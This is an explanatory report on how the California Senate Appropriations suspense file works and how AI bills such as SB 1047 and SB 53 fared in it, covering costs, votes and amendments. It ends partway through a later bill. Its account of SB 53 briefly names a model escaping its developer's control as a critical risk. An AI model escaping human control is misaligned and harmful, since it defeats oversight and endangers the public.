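# The California Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file and AI bills, 2024 to 2026

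## How the Senate suspense file works

The suspense file is a list of bills that the California Senate Appropriations Committee sets aside because they would cost the state more than a small sum. The committee later decides on all of them at one fast hearing, without testimony. It passes a bill to the full Senate, passes it with amendments, or holds it, which usually kills it for the rest of the two-year session. The Assembly, the legislature's other house, has its own Appropriations Committee and suspense file, with somewhat different rules, and a bill with significant costs has to get past both committees.

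Many of California's bills to regulate artificial intelligence have gone through the suspense file. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, went onto the Senate file and came off it months before the governor vetoed the bill. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, also went through the Senate file and became the state's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models.

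### A bill's path

A bill starts in its author's house, called the house of origin. A policy committee, such as health or public safety, first considers whether the bill is a good idea. If the bill would affect the state's finances, it then goes to Appropriations before the full house votes on it. The other house repeats these three steps, and if the bill passes both houses, the governor signs or vetoes it.

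Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, decides which bills count as fiscal. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist who writes about procedure, explains the tests in Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. A bill is fiscal if it would appropriate money, cause substantial state spending or revenue loss, or substantially cut spending by removing or shifting an agency's duties. Roughly 80 percent of bills go to an Appropriations Committee.

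The suspense file goes back at least several decades. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet that covers the state government, it began as a way to balance costly proposals against each other. A committee that votes on each bill as it arrives cannot know what other proposals will need the same money a month later.

### Which bills go on the file

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 require a bill to be referred to the suspense file if its fiscal impact in any single year is at least $50,000 from the General Fund, the state's main account, or from private funds. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which hold money, often from fees, reserved for a stated purpose.

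These amounts are tiny compared with the state budget. Governor Gavin Newsom's May 2025 spending plan totaled $322 billion, about six million times $50,000. A bill that requires a department to hire one person will usually exceed the threshold.

The broad definition of "fiscal impact" also makes more bills eligible for the suspense file. It includes higher costs, lower revenue and "cost pressures", meaning likely future demands for state money that a bill creates without directly requiring the spending. These count "notwithstanding any offsetting revenues", so revenue from a bill is not subtracted from its costs.

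Suppose a senator proposes a small regulator to license some type of company. It would cost $400,000 a year, which license fees would fully cover, so taxpayers would lose nothing. The bill would still go to the suspense file because it would spend more than $150,000 a year from a special fund, and the committee doesn't subtract fee revenue when it applies that threshold. If the regulator cost $120,000 a year, the bill would avoid the file if the money came from the special fund, but not if it came from the General Fund, which has a lower threshold.

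The committee judges a pilot project by what it would cost if the whole state adopted it. A bill for a one-county trial that costs the General Fund $30,000 goes on the suspense file, because running the trial in all 58 counties at the same price would cost about $1.7 million. The rules exempt a few routine money bills, such as those that settle legal claims against the state, when the chair of a budget or appropriations committee carries them.

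The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set a single general threshold of $150,000 for all funds and count revenue gains as well as losses. The committee also generally sends to suspense any bill whose main purpose is to create a task force, commission, report or study, regardless of cost. So an ordinary bill that costs the General Fund $80,000 would go only on the Senate's file, and a bill for a $20,000 study would go only on the Assembly's.

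### Getting onto the file, or around it

Referring a bill to the suspense file requires a majority vote of the members present and voting. At this first hearing, the author and witnesses are supposed to discuss money, and may discuss policy only if the chair or another member raises it. The author can skip the hearing by sending a letter before 5 p.m. on the preceding Thursday, but the chair must still let the public and the Department of Finance, the governor's budget office, speak on the bill.

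In practice, bill authors mostly do not attend. The transcript of the May 11, 2026, hearing in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026) records an agenda of 90 measures, all but one headed for the suspense file. Every suspense bill's author had waived presentation, and the Department of Finance had no comments and did not attend. For each suspense bill, the chair asked for supporters and opponents, usually heard from nobody, and moved the bill to the file.

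Chris Wysocki, speaking for the mobilehome park owners' group WMA, did use the time as the rules intend. He opposed SB 1092, a bill to give residents' organizations an option to buy their parks. He argued that the committee's analysis had missed the cost of defending the law in court and the property tax that the state and local governments would lose when nonprofits bought parks. The bill went to suspense anyway, and the committee passed it 5–2 three days later.

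Senate Rule 28.8 lets the chair send a bill without significant cost straight to the Senate floor, without a committee hearing. According to *A Second Type of Consent Calendar* (Micheli, 2026), any extra costs must be insignificant and need no new appropriation, and the bill must cause no significant loss of revenue. Micheli writes that the chair "must" send such bills to the floor, but the committee's own rules use "may". The difference matters less than it seems because the chair judges whether a cost is significant. Assembly Appropriations has no equivalent rule and uses consent calendars instead.

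Both routes appear in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 3, 2026* (2026), which cover 563 Assembly measures in one day. AB 40, on environmental review of coal terminals, went to the floor under Rule 28.8. The committee voted 7–0 to place each of AB 2 (penalties for injuries to children), AB 31 (tribal police) and AB 53 (tribal conservation land) on the suspense file. According to results the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted on August 13, AB 2 passed, AB 31 passed with amendments, and AB 53 stayed in committee.

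### The calendar

Each Appropriations Committee deals with its own house's bills in spring and the other house's bills in late summer.

| Suspense decisions | Senate Appropriations | Assembly Appropriations |
|---|---|---|
| January, even years | Senate bills carried over from the year before | Assembly bills carried over from the year before |
| May | Senate bills | Assembly bills |
| August | Assembly bills | Senate bills |

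The May hearing comes just before a deadline for fiscal committees to act on bills from their own house. It was held on May 16 in 2024, May 23 in 2025 and May 14 in 2026. The Senate committee's May hearing occasionally includes Assembly bills; there were two in 2026, and both passed. According to Capitol Weekly, the Senate and Assembly committees hold their August hearings on the same day at about the same time, because each wants to be sure that the other treats its house's bills fairly.

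Of the bills a committee holds in the first year of a session, only those it marks as "two-year" bills can still get a vote the next January. They must leave their house of origin by January 31. Bills that are simply held are dead for the session, according to Micheli (2024) in *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees' Actions*.

A Senate bill goes to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May and the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August, as SB 1047 did in 2024. The change of committee causes a lot of confusion because news reports tend to call both "Appropriations".

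### The suspense hearing

The committee had 332 measures to decide on at its hearing on May 14, 2026. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026), the chair, Sabrina Cervantes, opened by explaining that she would read out only the bills that were up for a vote. The committee was holding any bill she did not take up.

She then went through the bills alphabetically by author, giving each a brief description and a motion. She summed up any amendments in a phrase, such as delaying the guidelines by six months or cutting a tax exclusion for military pensions to $40,000. Several amendments made new spending depend on a later appropriation, which lets a program become law without a commitment to fund it. Instead of calling the roll, the committee for most bills reused either the unanimous 7–0 vote from an earlier bill or the 5–2 vote with both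 Republicans opposed. Afterwards the staff posted the results, with a short note on each amended bill and its revised cost.

The Senate Appropriations Committee neither votes on the bills it holds nor announces them, Micheli notes in Capitol Weekly. Assembly Appropriations does not vote on held bills either, but its chair reads them out.

### What the chair controls

The chair's formal powers are modest. She can decide when the committee hears a bill, limit the time for testimony, and apply Rule 28.8. She can also bring a bill on the suspense file before the committee after two days' notice in the Senate's daily agenda. The rules give her no power to kill a bill, and only the committee or the full Senate can release one from the file.

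The chair doesn't have to call up a bill, but bills must meet deadlines, so one she never calls up runs out of time. A majority of the committee or the full Senate could step in and move it, so when a bill is held, the chair, the committee and the Senate have all in effect left it there.

The rules do not cover how the chair draws up her list, so this account relies on reporting. Micheli writes that the chair and the leadership of the house generally settle the outcomes beforehand, with input from committee members, the minority party's leaders, staff, authors and interest groups. CalMatters reports that lawmakers decide ahead of time, in secret, and that the public hearing is a rapid announcement of the decisions. The May 2026 transcript is consistent with these accounts, since every motion that Cervantes put to the committee passed. Leadership also has leverage over the chair, because the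 President pro Tempore, the Senate's leader, appoints the chair of each committee, according to Ballotpedia's *Appropriations Committee, California State Senate*.

Anna Caballero, a Democrat from Merced, chaired the committee in 2024 and 2025. On December 23, 2025, President pro Tempore Monique Limón appointed Sabrina Cervantes, a Democrat from Riverside, to replace her, according to Cervantes's office (*Senator Sabrina Cervantes Appointed Senate Appropriations Committee Chair*, 2025). The change took effect on February 1, 2026, according to Limón's office (*Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments*), so the January 2026 decisions on carried-over bills still fell within Caballero's term.

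### How many bills the committee holds

Around a quarter of the Senate measures on the file die in May. The figures below are counts from the committee's official results.

| May hearing | Senate measures on the file | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 341 | 87 | 25.5% |
| 2025 | 432 | 125 | 28.9% |
| 2026 | 330 | 90 | 27.3% |

The 2024 and 2025 lines come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results May 16, 2024* and *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results May 23, 2025*. For 2026, the committee's *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results May 14, 2026* include two constitutional amendments and one resolution among the 90 measures held.

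The committee held 125 bills in 2025, but 11 were two-year bills, which *California Legislative House of Origin Suspense File Details* (Micheli, 2025) lists by number. Excluding those, it killed 114 bills, or 26.4 percent, so the rate barely changed over three years, two chairs and a changing budget. CalMatters described 2025 as more aggressive than 2024, which is true of the rate that includes the two-year bills. Assembly Appropriations was harsher in May 2025, when it held 35 percent of 666 measures.

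Micheli found that in May 2025 the Senate committee held 47 percent of the bills by Republican authors and 23 percent of those by Democrats.

A held bill can also come back under a new number. The committee held Senator Bob Archuleta's proposal on blue warning lights for emergency vehicles in May 2024 and again in May 2025. In May 2026 it passed the proposal 7–0, with an amendment that made the prison department's costs contingent on an appropriation. The committee passed Senator Roger Niello's bill for year-round standard time in 2024, but held new versions in 2025 and 2026.

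### The dispute over secrecy

The main complaint about the suspense file is that it lets legislators kill a bill without saying why. In a 2025 CalMatters article, which KQED ran as *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process*, Ryan Sabalow wrote that for most of the dead bills, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a few staff members and the governor's policy team would know the exact reason. Even a bill's author may not find out. Assemblymember Corey Jackson, whose child tax credit bill had died on suspense, told Sabalow, "You don't know in many cases" (quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's version of the article).

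Bills outside the suspense file also tend to die with few legislators recording a "no" vote. *Inside the Black Box of Appropriations*, from the cycling advocacy group CalBike, cites a CalMatters count of 2,043 bills that failed to reach the governor in the 2023–24 session. Legislators voted down only 25 of them. The rest died in committee, many in Appropriations.

Critics also argue that cost is often a pretext. CalMatters called it an open secret that lawmakers use the file to kill controversial bills and appease powerful interests. Its report on May 2025 includes some suggestive examples. The Senate committee held a bill to limit campaign contributions in school board and judicial races, which the California Teachers Association opposed. It also held two Republican bills that would have lengthened sentences for supplying fentanyl to minors and kept sex offenders out of the state's elderly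 parole program. The Senate's Republican leader, Brian Jones, called the process "anti-democratic".

It is hard to prove from cases like these that cost was a pretext, though. Opponents of the crime bills said that imprisoning more people would cost the state too much, and prison is expensive. A senator who disliked a bill on principle and one who worried about the budget would both have left it on the suspense file.

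Some of the committee's amendments also look a lot like policy decisions. In May 2026 it passed SB 1009, on juvenile detention, after deleting the use of an adult evidence standard in juvenile court, and SB 1283, on permits for electric vehicle chargers, after striking an explicit right to sue. Either change might save the courts some money, but Cervantes announced both without giving a reason.

Defenders of the file point to the budget. The state faced a $12 billion deficit in May 2025, and Caballero said that the committee had to make difficult choices to reduce costs. Cervantes made a similar case a year later, citing the state's finances and long-term obligations. Someone has to compare hundreds of spending proposals that each look affordable alone, and a single decision day is a sensible way to do it. Caballero acknowledged to CapRadio in August 2024 that "it's an inexact process."

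Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of Assembly Appropriations, told Sabalow it was unfair to call the process secretive, because anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in. She is right about the costs, but her answer doesn't cover the reasons for the committee's decisions. The estimates are also disputed. Sabalow reported that some Democrats had accused the Newsom administration of inflating its figures to sink health bills it disliked. The administration said its figures were accurate.

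The 2026 results suggest that cost alone decides few outcomes. On May 14 the committee held three bills calling for the State Library to study an official state butterfly, a state wasp and a state pinniped (a seal or sea lion). At the same hearing it passed AB 736, which would authorize $10 billion in housing bonds, according to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 1,000 Bills* (2026). There is nothing improper in these choices, which may well be right, and voters would have the final say on the bonds. But the choices are judgments about what is worth having, which the policy committees are supposed to make, and no one has to explain them at the suspense hearing.

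## SB 1047 in the two Appropriations Committees, 2024

SB 1047 went on the Senate committee's suspense file in May 2024 and the Assembly committee's in August, and both committees released it with amendments. The Senate committee made small changes, and the rewrite that drew news coverage took place in the Assembly.

### What the bill would have cost

In spring 2024 the bill covered AI models larger than any then available to the public. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers and the firms supplying their computing power would have to adopt safeguards against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. Before training a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. After training, the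 developer would have to test the model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

Four parts of the bill would cost the state money. The Frontier Model Division, a new office in the Department of Technology, would review developers' yearly safety certifications and issue guidance. CalCompute would be a public computing cluster for AI research. The attorney general could sue violators, which would take up court time. Executives would have to sign the certifications under penalty of perjury, so the committee's staff estimated the cost of jailing anyone who lied.

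The staff's May 3 analysis appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a collection of the bill's versions and committee analyses. The Department of Technology expected one-time costs of over $7 million and ongoing costs of over $9 million, nearly all for the division and CalCompute. It wanted 26 positions, 24 of them permanent, and outside consultants. The ongoing costs alone were about 180 times the committee's $50,000 General Fund threshold.

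The court and jail figures were much smaller and more speculative. A courtroom costs about $8,300 a day to run, and staff considered 50 hours of cases a significant cost. That comes to about $52,000, just over the threshold. Four two-day perjury trials a year would cost $66,400. Jailing one person costs a county about $29,000 a year, so one three-year sentence would cost $87,000. Staff put the possible jail costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which implies at least three such sentences annually. That number seems high for a bill that, by Wiener's account, applied to a very small handful of companies.

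The division could have charged developers fees to cover its reasonable costs, so in principle the industry might have paid for its own regulator. The committee ignores offsetting revenue, however, so the fees did not keep the bill off the suspense file. The fees would have gone into a fund that the division could spend only after an appropriation by the Legislature, and they would not have paid for CalCompute, the courts or the jails.

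The April 30 version of the bill allowed CalCompute to begin only if a later budget act funded it, but staff included it in the estimate.

### May 6: onto the Senate file

The Senate Appropriations Committee had 99 measures on its agenda on May 6, 2024. It could pass three that day, and the rest were headed for the suspense file. According to CalMatters' hearing transcript, the chair, Anna Caballero, asked witnesses to talk about money and avoid long policy discussions. The Department of Finance had no file on any of the bills and sent nobody.

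Wiener sat on the committee that day in place of Senator Angelique Ashby. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists him among its seven members. He had waived presentation of his bills, so he did not speak for SB 1047.

The only witness, Chris Micheli, a lobbyist who writes about legislative procedure, said in a single sentence that the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce supported SB 1047. Caballero asked for other supporters and then for opponents, and nobody came forward. She moved the bill to suspense "without objection". LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records this as a 7–0 vote, which would include Wiener's vote. His presence made no difference, since the committee sent every other suspense candidate to the file the same way.

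The state Chamber of Commerce, the tech trade group TechNet and several other associations had been on record against the bill since April. On May 8, an industry coalition wrote to the committee's members in a letter posted on the website of the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). The coalition argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately, which was the sort of policy argument that Caballero had asked witnesses to keep short.

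### May 16: off the Senate file

Ten days later the committee passed SB 1047 as amended by 5–0, with two of its seven members not voting. The staff's addendum lists the changes as "author amendments", so Wiener had at least agreed to them. They removed three of the Frontier Model Division's duties:

- running confidential forums where developers could share safety practices
- advising the Legislature on AI bills when asked
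- monitoring AI risks and the market for AI models

The division and its power to charge fees remained in the bill. CalCompute, the perjury provision, and developers' duties did not change.

These amendments probably saved a little money, but it is impossible to know how much because the addendum replaced the Department of Technology's dollar figures with the word "significant". The estimate for jail costs did not change. One amendment deleted the division's job of advising the Legislature. That would have helped with a concern in the May 3 analysis, where staff warned that the session's AI bills could duplicate work and give the Legislature inconsistent recommendations.

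Several other AI bills came off the file on the same day. The table below combines their May results, from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024), with their results in the Assembly, from the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Assembly Committee on Appropriations Suspense File* (2024).

| Bill | Subject | Senate Appropriations, May 16 | Assembly Appropriations, August 15 |
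|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Risk standards for AI in state contracts | Passed 7–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 893 | State AI research hub | Passed 7–0 | Held |
| SB 896 | State agencies' use of generative AI | Passed as amended 7–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 942 | Detecting and labeling AI-made content | Passed as amended 5–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 970 | AI-generated evidence in court | Held | Never reached it |
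| SB 1047 | Safety duties for the largest models | Passed as amended 5–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1120 | AI in health insurers' coverage decisions | Passed 7–0 | Passed |

SB 970, by Ashby, would have required the courts' governing body to write rules for claims that AI had generated or altered evidence. On May 6, Micheli's Los Angeles chamber was the only supporter to testify for the bill, as it was for SB 1047, and no one testified against SB 970. SB 942 had no witnesses at all. The committee passed SB 942 and SB 1047 and held SB 970, so the testimony did not predict the outcome.

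### The Assembly's estimate

The Senate passed SB 1047 32–1 on May 21, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a bill-tracking page. Two Assembly policy committees then reworked it. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed putting the Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and requiring outside audits of developers from 2028. It also cut an exemption for models that developers could show were not dangerous. By the time the bill reached Assembly Appropriations, it had been amended to move the division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

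Assembly Appropriations put the bill on its own suspense file on August 7. Its staff reported that the division and the board would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. CalCompute would add about $7.5 million in the first year and $7.4 million in each later year. Much of that would go to consultants, because private companies often paid AI specialists two or three times what the state could. Together, these would cost between $12 million and $18 million a year. The Department of Justice might need up to a few million more to enforce the law, and the courts' costs were unknown.

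This was well above the Senate staff's figure of just over $9 million a year for the division and CalCompute together, but still tiny beside the state's structural deficit, which the same analysis put in the tens of billions of dollars. Even of $10 billion, $18 million is less than 0.2 percent.

### August 15: the larger rewrite

On August 15 the committee, chaired by Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat, voted 11–3 to pass the bill as amended. Wiener had agreed to the amendments beforehand. Some of them clearly reduced the state's costs, while others had little to do with cost.

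The largest saving came from removing the Frontier Model Division. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* noted that the change would probably make the bill cheaper, which was important given the state's budget troubles. The savings were smaller than the division's whole budget because some of its work moved to other offices. Developers would now send their compliance statements to the attorney general, and the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations. The board also grew from five members to nine. Staff never published a figure for the savings, and the later floor analyses describe the costs to both the agency and the Department of Justice as "unknown but potentially significant".

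The amendments also scaled back CalCompute. Under the earlier text, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create the cluster. Under the amended text, a consortium would have designed a framework for it and reported by January 2026. This would have cost far less, although both versions depended on funding from the Legislature.

The change to the perjury provision, which replaced criminal penalties for false statements to the state with civil ones, is harder to explain by cost. Senate staff had counted jail costs in May, but Assembly staff listed none in August, so by the Assembly committee's own figures the change saved no jail spending. It did answer a political objection from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which had complained that developers faced "potential criminal liability".

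The new legal standard did not obviously save the state money either. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, an article from the privacy professionals' association, developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. Under the old wording, a developer's safety plan had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the new wording, the developer had to have been careful enough, a familiar test from negligence law that is generally easier to meet.

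Another amendment limited civil penalties to cases where a model had caused harm or threatened public safety. This might have reduced enforcement costs by leaving fewer grounds for suing, but the change originated with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Anthropic wrote to Wicks on July 23 proposing that the bill hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement before any harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported the letter. Wiener said that the amendments took the company's concerns into account, but that he had not accepted everything it asked for.

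The amendments also specified that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, meaning further training of someone else's model, would not count as its developer. This was meant to protect open-source developers, who build on models that companies release for free, and it had no clear effect on the state's costs.

One change made the bill stricter. Developers would have to hire outside auditors from 2026, two years earlier than in the July version.

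The fiscal case for the amendments rests mostly on the division and CalCompute. The other amendments seem to have come from a policy negotiation that happened to end in a fiscal committee. Anthropic's letter was addressed to the chair of Appropriations, but it was about when the state should be able to punish companies. After the vote, Wicks told the Los Angeles Times that many lawmakers were looking for rules that would provide guardrails without stifling innovation. She may also have cared about the cost, but she did not give it as a reason.

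Wiener accepted these changes and defended them in public, so it would be too strong to say that the committee imposed them. But he had good reason to accept them, because the committee could have held the bill without explanation.

Senate Appropriations also made a large policy change to an AI bill in 2024. AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned discriminatory uses of AI in areas such as housing, insurance and health care. According to KQED, the committee narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it.

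### What supporters and opponents made of it

Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Dan Hendrycks, who led the bill's main sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, credited months of talks with companies, startups and academics. Ari Kagan, a cofounder of the AI company Momentum, told CalMatters that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but he still wanted it to pass.

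Two advocacy groups thought the bill was too weak. Consumer Watchdog wrote in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the attorney general could now act only after a catastrophe. This seems to overstate the change, because Pluribus News and the Los Angeles Times both reported that a threat to public safety would be enough. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology said that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures "too performative" for the burden they placed on companies.

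Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill for other reasons. He called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for academic and open-source developers. The first claim is hard to accept, because the amendments removed a proposed regulator and a crime from the bill and narrowed the state's power to seek penalties, all of which would have mattered to a company facing enforcement. His criticism on open source was stronger, because a developer that released a large model for free would still have had to answer for its safety.

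Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on August 15, the day of the committee vote, urging him to veto the bill if it passed. They may not have seen the new amendments. Meta declined to comment on them, but a week earlier its state policy manager had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

Anthropic, whose requests had shaped many of the amendments, at first said only that it was reviewing the new language. It later cautiously favored the bill, according to IAPP.

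The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30–9 the next day, according to BillSponsor. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

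## SB 53 and other AI bills in 2025

SB 53 became law with safety and reporting duties that the Senate Appropriations Committee never considered. When the committee passed the bill in May 2025, it covered only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Assembly added the safety and reporting duties that summer, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated their cost.

### SB 53 in the Senate

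Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He kept two parts of the old bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a 14-member consortium that would draw up a plan for CalCompute by January 2027 and then dissolve. The bill would also protect employees who reported a "critical risk" to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The bill defined this as a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The protections would apply only at companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power.

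Senate Appropriations placed the bill on its suspense file in a 6–0 vote on April 21. Wiener had waived his presentation, and nobody testified for or against the bill, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The chair, Anna Caballero, told the audience that the hearing was "about the budget, not about the merits of the Bill".

The staff's estimate appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a collection of the bill's versions and analyses. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend between $2.5 million and $7.5 million from the General Fund, depending on the size of the computing system the consortium had to plan. Even the lower figure was 50 times the committee's threshold. The estimate was still modest compared with that for SB 1047, which Senate staff had expected to cost over $9 million a year. SB 53 created no new regulator, and its consortium would only plan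 CalCompute. The committee counted the consortium's cost even though it could not start work until the Legislature funded it.

On May 23 the committee voted 6–0, with one member not voting, to pass SB 53 as amended. The changes, which the staff's addendum calls "author amendments", mostly widened the whistleblower protections. Employees could now also report a risk to their superiors, and developers could not use contracts to silence employees or outside firms that helped assess the risks.

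The fiscal committee's amendments would not obviously save the state money. The revised analysis left the CalCompute estimate unchanged and added the possible cost to the courts of hearing cases under the bill, so the amendments, if anything, made the bill slightly more expensive.

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 on May 28. Its floor analysis listed 27 supporters and no opponents.

### What the Assembly added

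After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to report on how the state should regulate the most advanced models. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. On July 8, Wiener amended SB 53 to require both.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would require a large developer to publish a safety protocol, and a report on its risk assessments whenever it released a new model. The developer would have 15 days to tell the attorney general about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control that injured someone.

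The Privacy Committee then added its own requirements. From 2030, developers would have to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they were following their protocols. The committee chose the late start to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. It also exempted developers with annual revenue below $100 million.

By August the bill had organized opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. On August 7, Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, and its allies sent a letter in support, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), to Buffy Wicks, the chair of Assembly Appropriations. Like the industry letter against SB 1047 a year earlier, it made policy arguments as well as fiscal ones, describing the transparency requirements the bill would place on the largest developers.

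The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its own suspense file on August 20. The committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists more costs than the Senate's did in May.

| Cost to the state | Senate Appropriations, May | Assembly Appropriations, August |
|---|---|---|
| Planning CalCompute | $2.5 million to $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Justice Department | None listed | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year |
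| University of California, if it ran CalCompute | None listed | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Labor Commissioner | None listed | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Courts | Unknown, potentially significant | Unknown |

The Justice Department's money would pay for outside consultants and eight posts: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. They would review incident reports, investigate violations and take developers to court. The department said it could not do this work within its existing budget.

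The Government Operations Agency could not break down its $2.5 million estimate for CalCompute, and the committee's staff thought the real cost might be under $1 million.

### Why the audits disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11–1 on August 29 to pass SB 53 with amendments. The amended text, which was published on September 2, removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

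The audits would have cost the state very little, although the timing of their removal makes it look like a budget cut. Developers would have hired the auditors, who would have sent the attorney general only a short summary of each audit. The Justice Department also expected to need its $2 million a year well before the first audits in 2030, so the audits can account for little of that amount.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the bill again on September 11 and gave a different reason, writing that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes starts with the audits and includes a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. It also includes the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, which undid part of what the Senate committee had added in May.

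That explanation covers more than a dozen changes, so it doesn't show who wanted the audits removed. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, quotes the Chamber of Progress at length. The group complained about a vague definition of catastrophic risk, burdensome safety protocols and the exposure of business secrets. It did not mention audits in that passage, although another opponent may have objected to them.

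Further amendments on September 5 moved incident reporting from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. These changes took away much of the work that the eight Justice Department posts were meant to do. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the Senate's final vote, still quoted the August estimate for those posts.

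The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. The bill had drawn no opposing votes in May. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a dated history of the bill, shows no return to Senate Appropriations before the Senate's September vote, so the full Senate voted on the transparency duties without its fiscal committee having examined what they would cost.

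Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law left CalCompute dependent on a later appropriation.

### Other AI bills on May 23

On May 23, the Senate Appropriations Committee decided at least 13 bills on AI and closely related technology, including SB 53. It passed eight of them and held five, according to its official results. The table leaves out SB 53.

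| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | Passed 5–1 |
| SB 11 | AI-generated imitations of people | Passed as amended 6–0 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Passed 5–0 |
| SB 420 | Automated decision systems | Passed as amended 4–1 |
| SB 503 | AI in health care | Passed 6–0 |
| SB 524 | Police use of AI | Passed as amended 5–1 |
| SB 833 | Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure | Passed 6–0 |
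| SB 44 | Neural data from brain-computer interfaces | Held |
| SB 366 | AI and employment | Held |
| SB 468 | Protecting personal information in high-risk AI systems | Held |
| SB 579 | Working group on AI and mental health | Held |
| SB 813 | Multistakeholder regulatory organizations | Held |

The committee held five of the 13 AI bills, or 38 percent, compared with 29 percent of all Senate bills on the file that day. The gap depends on which bills count as AI bills, so it may not mean that the committee was harder on AI. The committee also passed three bills on pricing algorithms (SB 52, SB 295 and SB 384). Including those lowers the share to 31 percent, and also leaving out SB 44, which is about brain data more than AI, lowers it to 27 percent.

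The results list the votes but no costs or reasons, so some choices are hard to interpret. SB 579 and SB 53 would both have had the Government Operations Agency assemble a group of experts to write a report. Both went onto the file on April 21 without testimony. A month later the committee passed SB 53 and held SB 579. The committee may have had a good reason, since SB 53 also protected whistleblowers, but it did not publish one.

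The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, sent experts to testify in April for SB 11, SB 468 and SB 833. SB 11 would have required warnings to users of software that can imitate real people, and SB 833 concerned state agencies in charge of services such as energy and transportation. Of the three bills, the committee held only SB 468, which would have required AI developers and the businesses using their systems to secure the personal information they processed.

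### Assembly bills in August

On August 29, while Assembly Appropriations was deciding on SB 53, Senate Appropriations considered the Assembly's bills. *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 29, 2025* (2025) covers 425 measures. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's Privacy Committee, wrote two of the main AI bills among them, and their estimated costs were very different.

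AB 1064 would have banned certain high-risk AI products for children, including some companion chatbots. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimates that the Justice Department would need about $500,000 a year or less to pay for one attorney, one legal secretary and $100,000 in expert advice. The courts might also face significant costs, because the bill created a new right to sue and let winning plaintiffs recover their attorney's fees. Staff estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500.

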